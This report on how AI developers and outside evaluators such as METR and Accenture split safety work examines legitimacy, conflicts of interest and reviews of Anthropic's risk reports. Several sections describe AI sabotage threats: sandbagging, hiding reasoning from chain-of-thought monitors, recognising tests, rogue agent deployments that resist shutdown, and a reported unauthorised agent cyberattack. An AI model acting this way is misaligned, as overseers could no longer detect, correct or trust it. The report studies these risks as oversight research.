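# How AI companies and outside partners divide safety work, and whether the division is trusted

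## What safety work is divided, and what legitimacy means

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, they try to establish what it can do, build safeguards against its misuse, and protect it from theft. They do much of this safety work themselves and pass some of it to nonprofit research groups, consultancies, security contractors, data workers and government institutes. As well as the quality of the work, this split affects who believes the results, because people outside a company cannot see most of what happens inside it and have to decide whom to trust.

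*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks it covers into four kinds. People may deliberately misuse a model, for example for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The model may behave in ways nobody intended, such as permanently deleting critical files. Someone may steal the model or its users' data. Harm may also arise from people's interactions with these systems, for example through emotional dependence.

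### From training to release

Suppose a developer is planning a new language model. Before training starts, its staff estimate what the model will be able to do, partly by studying smaller, similar models, and they inspect the training data. They must also decide how well to guard the model, since it could be stolen before its public release. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that outsiders should take part even at this stage, because problems may cost less to fix early.

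During training, people write sample answers, rate the model's answers, and label violent or sexual text so that software can learn to recognise it. Testers examine unfinished versions to see whether the model's abilities exceed what the developer's safeguards can handle.

Safety work is busiest between the end of training and release. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model would help someone who wanted a biological weapon, and look for bad tendencies such as deception. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards, while security specialists try to break into the computers that hold it. Staff then write up the results in a system card, a public document that accompanies the release. Some developers also write a risk report, in which they present their own argument and evidence about how much risk their models pose. Finally, executives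 decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Testing continues after release because users discover abilities that nobody noticed before.

These tasks fall into three groups. Evaluation measures what a model does and how well its safeguards hold. The developer's own staff do it first and with the fullest access. Third-party evaluators, which OpenAI calls "assessors", then repeat or extend some of it. They are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, and they include nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

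Oversight means checking whether a company kept its commitments, whether its risk report is sound, and whether its security matches its claims. Executives, boards and regulators usually do this, and outsiders do it less often. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that third-party work still focused on models and seldom covered safety culture or how a company governs risk. The most formal kind of oversight is an audit, in which an auditor with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard.

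Exposed work is safety work that can harm the people who do it. A worker who labels descriptions of abuse may suffer psychologically, and a contractor who runs hacking tests may cause a security breach and face a lawsuit or public blame. Developers often buy such work from contractors, so the people most at risk may not be the developers' own employees. Some exposed work is also evaluation. Anderljung and colleagues ask for legal protection of good-faith testers against liability and retaliation, because a tester who fears a lawsuit will follow a checklist instead of looking for unknown faults.

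### Checks by the maker, the buyer and an independent body

Other industries have long classified product checks by who does them. If a manufacturer tests its own coffee pot and declares it safe, that is a first-party check. If a hotel chain tries out a few pots before ordering a thousand, that is a second-party check. A third-party check comes from an independent laboratory with no interest in the sale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which teaches this scheme, adds in its slides that the laboratory does have a financial interest in the assessment itself. NIST's guide *Learn the Basics* treats government separately because of its unique role where regulations set the requirements.

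The coffee pot example comes from *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), which uses it to make a different point. A buyer who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe can't rely on a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. An honest and competent laboratory could certify the pot against that standard, and the certificate would still not cover the part most likely to hurt someone.

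A developer's own tests of its model are first-party checks. A bank that tries out a chatbot before buying a licence makes a second-party check, and METR or a government institute makes a third-party one. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which creates potential conflicts of interest, meaning financial, career or personal ties that give an evaluator a reason to favour the developer. Even a thorough test of the model alone does not cover dangers in how the company guards or uses it.

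AI systems are harder to evaluate than coffee pots in two ways. A laboratory can buy a coffee pot and take it apart, but outsiders can't look inside a closed model unless its developer agrees. Developers also keep changing their systems after a test, which doesn't happen to the pot, so a finding that was right at the time can mislead within days or weeks.

### What legitimacy is

An evaluator can pass every test of independence and still have no influence if nobody accepts it as a proper body to do the job. Sociologists of organisations call this acceptance legitimacy, and most of them start from Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). The paper defines legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions of some social group. The same organisation can therefore have legitimacy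 with one group and lack it with another.

Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A bank, for example, accepts an evaluator's report because it saves the bank the cost of running its own tests. Moral legitimacy rests on the belief that something is right. A citizen may support outside testing because she thinks no company should be the only judge of its own product, even if she never uses a chatbot. Cognitive legitimacy rests on habit and on being easy to understand. Few people ask why a large company has a financial auditor, and most would find it strange if it had none. AI evaluators are too new to have much cognitive legitimacy.

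Twenty-one years later, Suchman and three co-authors revised the account in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016). They dropped the word "desirable", which blurred legitimacy with status and reputation, and added a regulatory criterion, conformity with rules and laws. They also distinguished organisations that an audience has examined and found "proper" from those it has "accepted" without a recent examination. In their example, shoppers take a long-established food company for granted, while state inspectors examine it from time to time. They argue that legitimacy is more secure when it goes unexamined. They add that a regulator may give a prominent organisation only pro forma scrutiny, in which case official approval also reflects habit more than inspection.

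Legitimacy can therefore reduce the scrutiny that would show whether an organisation deserves it. Seeking legitimacy too openly can also make an organisation look manipulative, as *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* describes. A developer that advertises its outside testers at every launch could run this risk.

The legitimacy of the division depends on five audiences. The public mostly cannot judge a safety test and relies on the press and on people it already trusts. Governments decide whether to leave the division of work to the companies or to regulate it, and they also buy AI systems. Customers want to know whether they can rely on a product and who answers for it if it fails. Researchers can read the methods, and they notice what an evaluator did not get to see. The developers' own staff must cooperate with the outsiders and may raise the alarm themselves. These audiences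 apply different criteria, and they influence one another. Deephouse and colleagues conclude that an organisation under challenge rarely satisfies everyone and has to find out what each audience cares about and reassure enough of them.

### Legitimacy and warranted trust

None of this establishes that an organisation is reliable. Warranted trust is trust supported by evidence of reliability. People may trust an organisation without such evidence, or not trust it even when the evidence exists.

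Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had legitimacy it did not warrant. Outside auditors had approved its accounts, and investors relied on them, but the auditors had failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this failure to the auditors' lack of independence from Enron's management, their reasons not to criticise it, formulaic standards, and an oversight committee that lacked expertise and resources. Brundage and colleagues warn of the danger when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" that persisted after the reforms that followed Enron. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited, so even a sound audit can attract more trust than it warrants.

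The opposite case appeared in China after the 2008 milk scandal. Distrust after such a scandal spreads from the guilty companies to the rest of the industry and can last for years, so even a dairy with clean milk and careful tests could lose its customers. An AI evaluator may be in the same position if it does good work under a contract that forbids publication, because outsiders have no way to find out whether the work is reliable.

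The Enron pattern is worse for safety because an undeserved good reputation leads people to stop looking for problems, whereas unfair suspicion wastes money and time. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny could create "a false sense of security". Surveys, the subject of a later section, can show how much trust outside involvement produces, but not whether that trust is warranted.

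### The first outside tests

The confusion between a test and an audit goes back to the first well-known case. In 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, looked for risky abilities such as power-seeking. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the released version, which had improvements relevant to some of those abilities. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would need further experiments without those limits.

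METR, formerly ARC Evals, later corrected people who took it for an auditor. It said its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not be considered an audit, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations. Its staff had signed non-disclosure agreements and were neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. The companies had not formally promised to consider the results when deciding on release.

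In 2024 a blogger who tracked the companies' safety practices complained that they hardly used external evaluators. As far as the public record showed, METR had been given no special access to models since the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety believed it routinely saw them before release. The blogger also objected to companies presenting red-teaming as if it were evaluation. By his rough figures, red-teaming meant several experts spending about ten hours each, while a serious evaluation used test suites that had taken a team about 10,000 hours to build. Readers pointed out that Google DeepMind was an exception. It had given outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, let them turn the safety filters down or off, and paid them.

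The complaint no longer holds in that form. By December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In a few collaborations, the institutes also saw internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR had reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems. In 2026, Anthropic used embedded evaluators, third-party staff who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. But in late 2025, most evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access, and those with more worked under individual contracts whose terms the public could rarely read.

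### Six questions

Outsiders now work in so many roles that the terms of each arrangement matter more than the fact that an outsider took part. Anderljung and colleagues, building on earlier work by Raji, argue that scrutineers can be independent only if the developer gives up some control over how they are chosen and paid, what questions and methods they use, what they can access, and what happens to their results. Six questions about these terms, and about the hazards of work that exposes people to harm, apply to every case that follows.

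1. Who chooses the outsider? A developer with a free choice can pick a friendly evaluator and drop a harsh one.
2. Who pays? The money may come from the developer, from donors or from a government. Payment in kind counts as well: companies gave METR free computing credits in its early pilots.
3. What may the outsider see? Access runs from the public product, through versions without safety filters, to the model's inner workings, internal documents and interviews with staff. Whoever grants access can stop an inquiry by withholding it.
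4. Who may publish? Many contracts give the developer a redaction right, a right to remove stated kinds of information from the evaluator's publication. Some secrets deserve protection, such as details that would help someone build a weapon, but readers cannot easily tell a security cut from an embarrassing one.
5. Who bears the harm if the work goes wrong? It may be the developer, the contractor, the individual worker, or a bystander whose computers a test has damaged.
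6. Who decides what happens next? An evaluator may find a serious danger and have no power to delay a release by a day.

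## METR's reviews of companies' risk reports from outside

One way to divide safety work is for the developer to make the argument about risk and an outsider to criticize it. Anthropic, for example, writes a risk report about its own models, and METR reads it, asks for more evidence and publishes its judgment. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though companies give it access and computing credits.

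METR does not build its own case from scratch in these reviews, so it may miss a danger that Anthropic overlooked. But a reviewer can examine a company's reasons for believing its model is safe, including facts about training that no test of the finished model would reveal.

Anthropic volunteered for the first review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released the report on 28 October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. The public was already using the models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so no release depended on the result.

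### The argument METR had to judge

The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen. For instance, a model that helps with research might deliberately do poor work on safety experiments, hide weaknesses in code, or poison its successors' training data.

Anthropic made three general claims against all nine. It said that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of unsupervised work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

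Much of this depends on the chain of thought. If a model has to write out a complicated plan before it can carry it out, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch the plan. This argument is weaker if training has taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, and some of METR's most productive questions to Anthropic were about this possibility.

### How the October 2025 review worked

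METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in an appendix. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report, marked with its planned redactions and the replacement wording. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel. METR also received the draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell short of its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

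METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", as it had asked OpenAI to do for GPT-5. The checklist contained assumptions that METR needed for its analysis but could not test. One was that Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way intended or likely to silently reduce a capability covered by its thresholds for autonomy and AI research. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in an evaluation. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and explain why. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let its own employees read them, so that many people could notice a false answer.

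METR also wanted to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a limited check on the whole checklist.

The written follow-up questions covered five subjects:

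- how Anthropic checked that its monitors were accurate
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- the growth in computing power between models
- training pressure on the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it

On the last point Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

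Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest case in METR's reviews of an outsider's question leading a company to correct its account of its own model. It also shows how much METR depended on Anthropic's good faith, because METR learned the better answer only after Anthropic had checked again.

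METR could not directly verify the figures for effective compute, an estimate of the computation used to train a model that also accounts for better algorithms. The figures mattered because Anthropic's argument rested partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than earlier models, which had caused no catastrophe.

Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR examined their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, how those reasons weighed against the public's interest, and whether any missing text affected METR's own disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else had been removed. At METR's suggestion, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute. The number itself stayed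 secret, so the public has to rely on METR for it, and METR has to rely on Anthropic.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had penalised the model during training when it was caught cheating on tasks, and such penalties may teach a model to stop cheating or to stop mentioning it. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of cheating in the chain of thought had fallen at the same rate as cheating in the code. It would have expected the mentions to fall faster if the model were learning to hide them. METR did not think anyone knew what rates to expect and called the evidence overstated. It still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

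An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, because Anthropic had addressed many of the objections in the meantime. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication and asked for no changes.

When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust and that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process. Such a developer could give false answers to the checklist, prepare its volunteers before the interviews and supply figures that METR cannot check.

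### The Claude Opus 4.6 review of March 2026

For the next model under review, Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both and advised readers to start with its review of the February version. Access to both reviews was an improvement on October, when readers could learn how many objections had disappeared during the process but could not read the earlier review.

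METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though less fully than before. In October it had agreed outright with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes to sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, METR agreed outright on five of eight and "mostly" on the other three. It marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

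METR had two major objections. The first concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise these scenarios as artificial, and if they did, their good behaviour would reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

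METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR also complained that the report contained few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. In October it had recommended including more, but Anthropic does not have to follow a reviewer's recommendations.

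METR privately sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and several of the answers led it to soften or drop an objection, even though the information never appeared in Anthropic's report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

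In another private message, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the report had stated. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had no reason to change their view on either point.

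### A report that did not support its conclusion

By this time Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version called for a risk report every three to six months but committed less firmly to outside review. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review.

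The first report under the new policy, dated February 2026, included a section on automated research and development, which is a concern because AI systems that can do AI research might improve faster than people can build safeguards for them. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

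On 8 May 2026 METR published its finding that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It mostly criticized another survey, in which Anthropic had asked about the use of its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small error that matters more because the survey was small.

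Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research. METR's broader objection was that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before that point, and that this speedup could also add to the danger. For example, if AI lets a laboratory's researchers work twice as fast, its safety staff have half as long to prepare for the next model, even though nobody's job has been automated.

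Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it comes too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model. The March review had a similar weakness, since METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

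METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response, and it wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. This updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. As in March, METR directed readers to the original review.

### The August 2026 report

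Anthropic's 186-page second report under the new policy appeared in mid-August. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests for that risk had become too easy for the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, which had been METR's main objection in March.

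METR reviewed the two sections separately and on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

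The review appeared on 20 October. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that a METR team would get employee-level access and could publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Jurkovic and his co-authors had begun the review under the older terms and expected later work to have different terms.

METR saw far more information for its second review because it was also investigating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the level of capability meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

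This disagreement went further than the one in May, when METR agreed with the conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. This time, METR doubted whether Anthropic had applied its own warning threshold correctly. Anthropic had written the threshold, had updated it since the previous report, and also judged whether its models had crossed it.

Anthropic gave METR access but could redact any non-public information from its review, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the same day to METR's wider investigation. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.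 He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. That may well be true, and it means the public is likely to see less of the evidence for more sensitive findings.

### Four companies in one assessment

In spring 2026 METR also tried writing a risk assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Most evaluations take place around a model's public release, so they can miss what a company does with a more capable model it has not released.

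Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve its text, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions after hearing their comments.

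In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they were able to do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

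METR was unusually open about the concessions it made to the companies. A company could leave without public notice until it had approved its disclosures, so readers would not know if another developer had joined and then left because it disliked its private report. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the companies, METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

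Sharing secrets with an evaluator also carries a risk for companies, because attackers could steal them from the evaluator. An August 2026 notice in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to the same list, METR staff tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

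### What a published disagreement is worth

A reviewer's approval is informative only if the reviewer would have objected to a bad report. In its May 2026 review, METR showed that it would say publicly that an argument of Anthropic's had failed. Before then, a sceptic could suspect that METR would always end up agreeing with Anthropic, since it depended on the company for access and had twice agreed with its overall conclusion. The May review weakens that suspicion and makes METR's earlier agreement more informative.

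Anthropic opened its reasoning to a critic and continued to do so after a bad review, which gives people some reason to believe that it isn't hiding its weak points. But people who learn that it counted a missing survey answer as a negative one should trust its next survey less.

The verdicts are also easy to quote selectively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote in a heading that METR questions the methodology of the risk report but affirms that the risk is low. A company's sales staff can cite the low risk and its critics can cite the doubts about methodology, and neither would be misquoting METR.

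In all the reviews whose verdicts are described here, METR agreed on the most important point, that the catastrophic risk was low, and each review concerned models that Anthropic had already built and was using. Nobody has yet seen METR conclude that the risk from a finished model is high while its developer is waiting to release it. The developer would then have much stronger reasons to redact, delay or end the cooperation, and under the terms of these reviews it would still make the release decision itself.

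## Accenture as an evaluator paid by Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also uses Anthropic's products and helps sell them. METR, by contrast, took no fee for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

The plan began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his reasons were that AI was getting better at developing more advanced AI, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

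Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic could bring in evaluators without anyone else's agreement, and Amodei promised it would.

The evaluators would have an employee's level of access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei wanted them to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) during training. METR lacked this kind of access in 2025, so it had to rely on Anthropic's answers about training pressure on the chain of thought, which an evaluator with an employee's access might have been able to check directly.

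Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the oversight is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access. In October, nobody had yet settled how to fund such evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

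### The agreement of 18 September

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. They will be able to watch models during training, follow the decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and speak directly to its employees.

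Accenture described Faculty as a recognised expert in testing models for some of the leading AI labs. Faculty also helped develop an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic expects Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI to help too. Accenture's consultants regularly do work such as connecting a bank's chatbot to its payment system, which a nonprofit that studies rogue agents may never have seen.

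Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic said these evaluators could report incidents and better inform the public about the risks, but without standards it is unclear whether Accenture could publish a finding over Anthropic's objection.

Both companies wrote that they "expect" to invest at least $1 billion each over five years, which is weaker than a commitment. The figure is planned investment, not Accenture's fee. Anthropic described it as money for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture's press release described it more broadly as investment "in AI safety". Under that broader description, Accenture could count work that has little to do with checking Anthropic.

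Anthropic chose Accenture as the evaluator and pays it directly, so Accenture could lose this contract and the next one by offending Anthropic.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility" and that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. This makes it harder for Anthropic to blame Accenture publicly if a dangerous model gets through, though it does not settle who would pay damages. It also means that if Faculty reports a weak safeguard, Anthropic will still decide whether to release the model. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic plans to keep training and releasing frontier models while the evaluators work.

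### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On 9 December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to Accenture's clients. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture would also give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment. The companies planned joint products for banks, health care and the public sector, and a jointly funded centre to design more.

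Accenture confirmed that this deal lasts three years, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, so it should end around December 2028, a little over two years into the five-year evaluation programme. Accenture may then be negotiating a new sales deal with Anthropic while its staff are writing up the faults in Anthropic's models.

Suppose Faculty finds that Claude hides its mistakes on long tasks. The finding would help Anthropic fix the model, but it would be awkward for Accenture's consultants to explain to a bank where they have just installed Claude. Faculty's staff know what their parent company sells, so they might soften the report without being told to. Keeping the two businesses apart may be harder because Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

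In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar conflict because it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. After Enron's collapse, US law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but no such law covers AI evaluators.

Some facts count in Accenture's favour. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it depends far less on one client than a small evaluator would. It also works with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. TechInformed reported that Accenture had announced that partnership eight days before the Anthropic deal, and that it included ChatGPT for tens of thousands of Accenture staff. If Claude's reputation suffered, Accenture could steer clients towards ChatGPT. Accenture also has a reason to look for faults, since a client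 whose Claude system fails will complain to the firm that installed it.

That last reason gives Accenture a good incentive to find faults but a much weaker one to publish them, because it can protect its clients by getting Anthropic to fix a problem quietly. The public would learn about the problem only if Accenture and Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Accenture buys Claude for its own developers and earns money by installing it for others, so its evaluations partly resemble what NIST calls second-party checks. Such checks can be thorough, but they are meant to protect the buyer, and Amodei promised evaluators who would also inform the public.

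Accenture may find it easier to persuade customers than researchers. It serves about 9,000 clients, and those that already take its advice on software may accept its judgment of Claude out of habit. Such habitual acceptance, a form of cognitive legitimacy, would not make Faculty's tests more reliable.

### The open letter

On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators, who have an obvious interest in the rules for their own work and in keeping out large competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the signatories' minimum conditions for an organisation that does this work:

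- no frontier AI company should own or govern it
- it should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies
- it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings

These conditions would let a developer pay its evaluator, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. A flat fee for Accenture would meet that condition, and Accenture would meet the one on ownership because it is a listed company that no AI developer controls. The condition that other commercial business be insignificant is harder to meet. It is hard to see how a joint business group with Anthropic and 30,000 trained staff could count as insignificant, and Accenture also has a large partnership with OpenAI.

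Anthropic answered part of this objection in its announcement. It said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic had already proposed this in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use several evaluators with different sources of funding. Its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

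*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was paying its evaluator while arguing that the money should come from elsewhere. That is not dishonest. If Anthropic had waited for a government fund, it might have gone years without embedded evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the document that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September as a signal that there will be no government regulation for now, so Anthropic's temporary funding of its evaluator could last a long time.

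The more serious weakness in Anthropic's answer is that it addresses only the fee. Even if a government or a pooled fund paid Faculty's entire bill, Accenture would still have a commercial conflict because it sells Claude. That conflict would end only if Accenture stopped either selling Claude or doing evaluations for Anthropic, or if Anthropic chose an evaluator that doesn't sell its models.

### METR's money and staff

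METR avoids both problems because, it says, it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, which is a lot for a nonprofit in this field, but each partner in the Accenture agreement expects to spend nearly three times as much in an average year.

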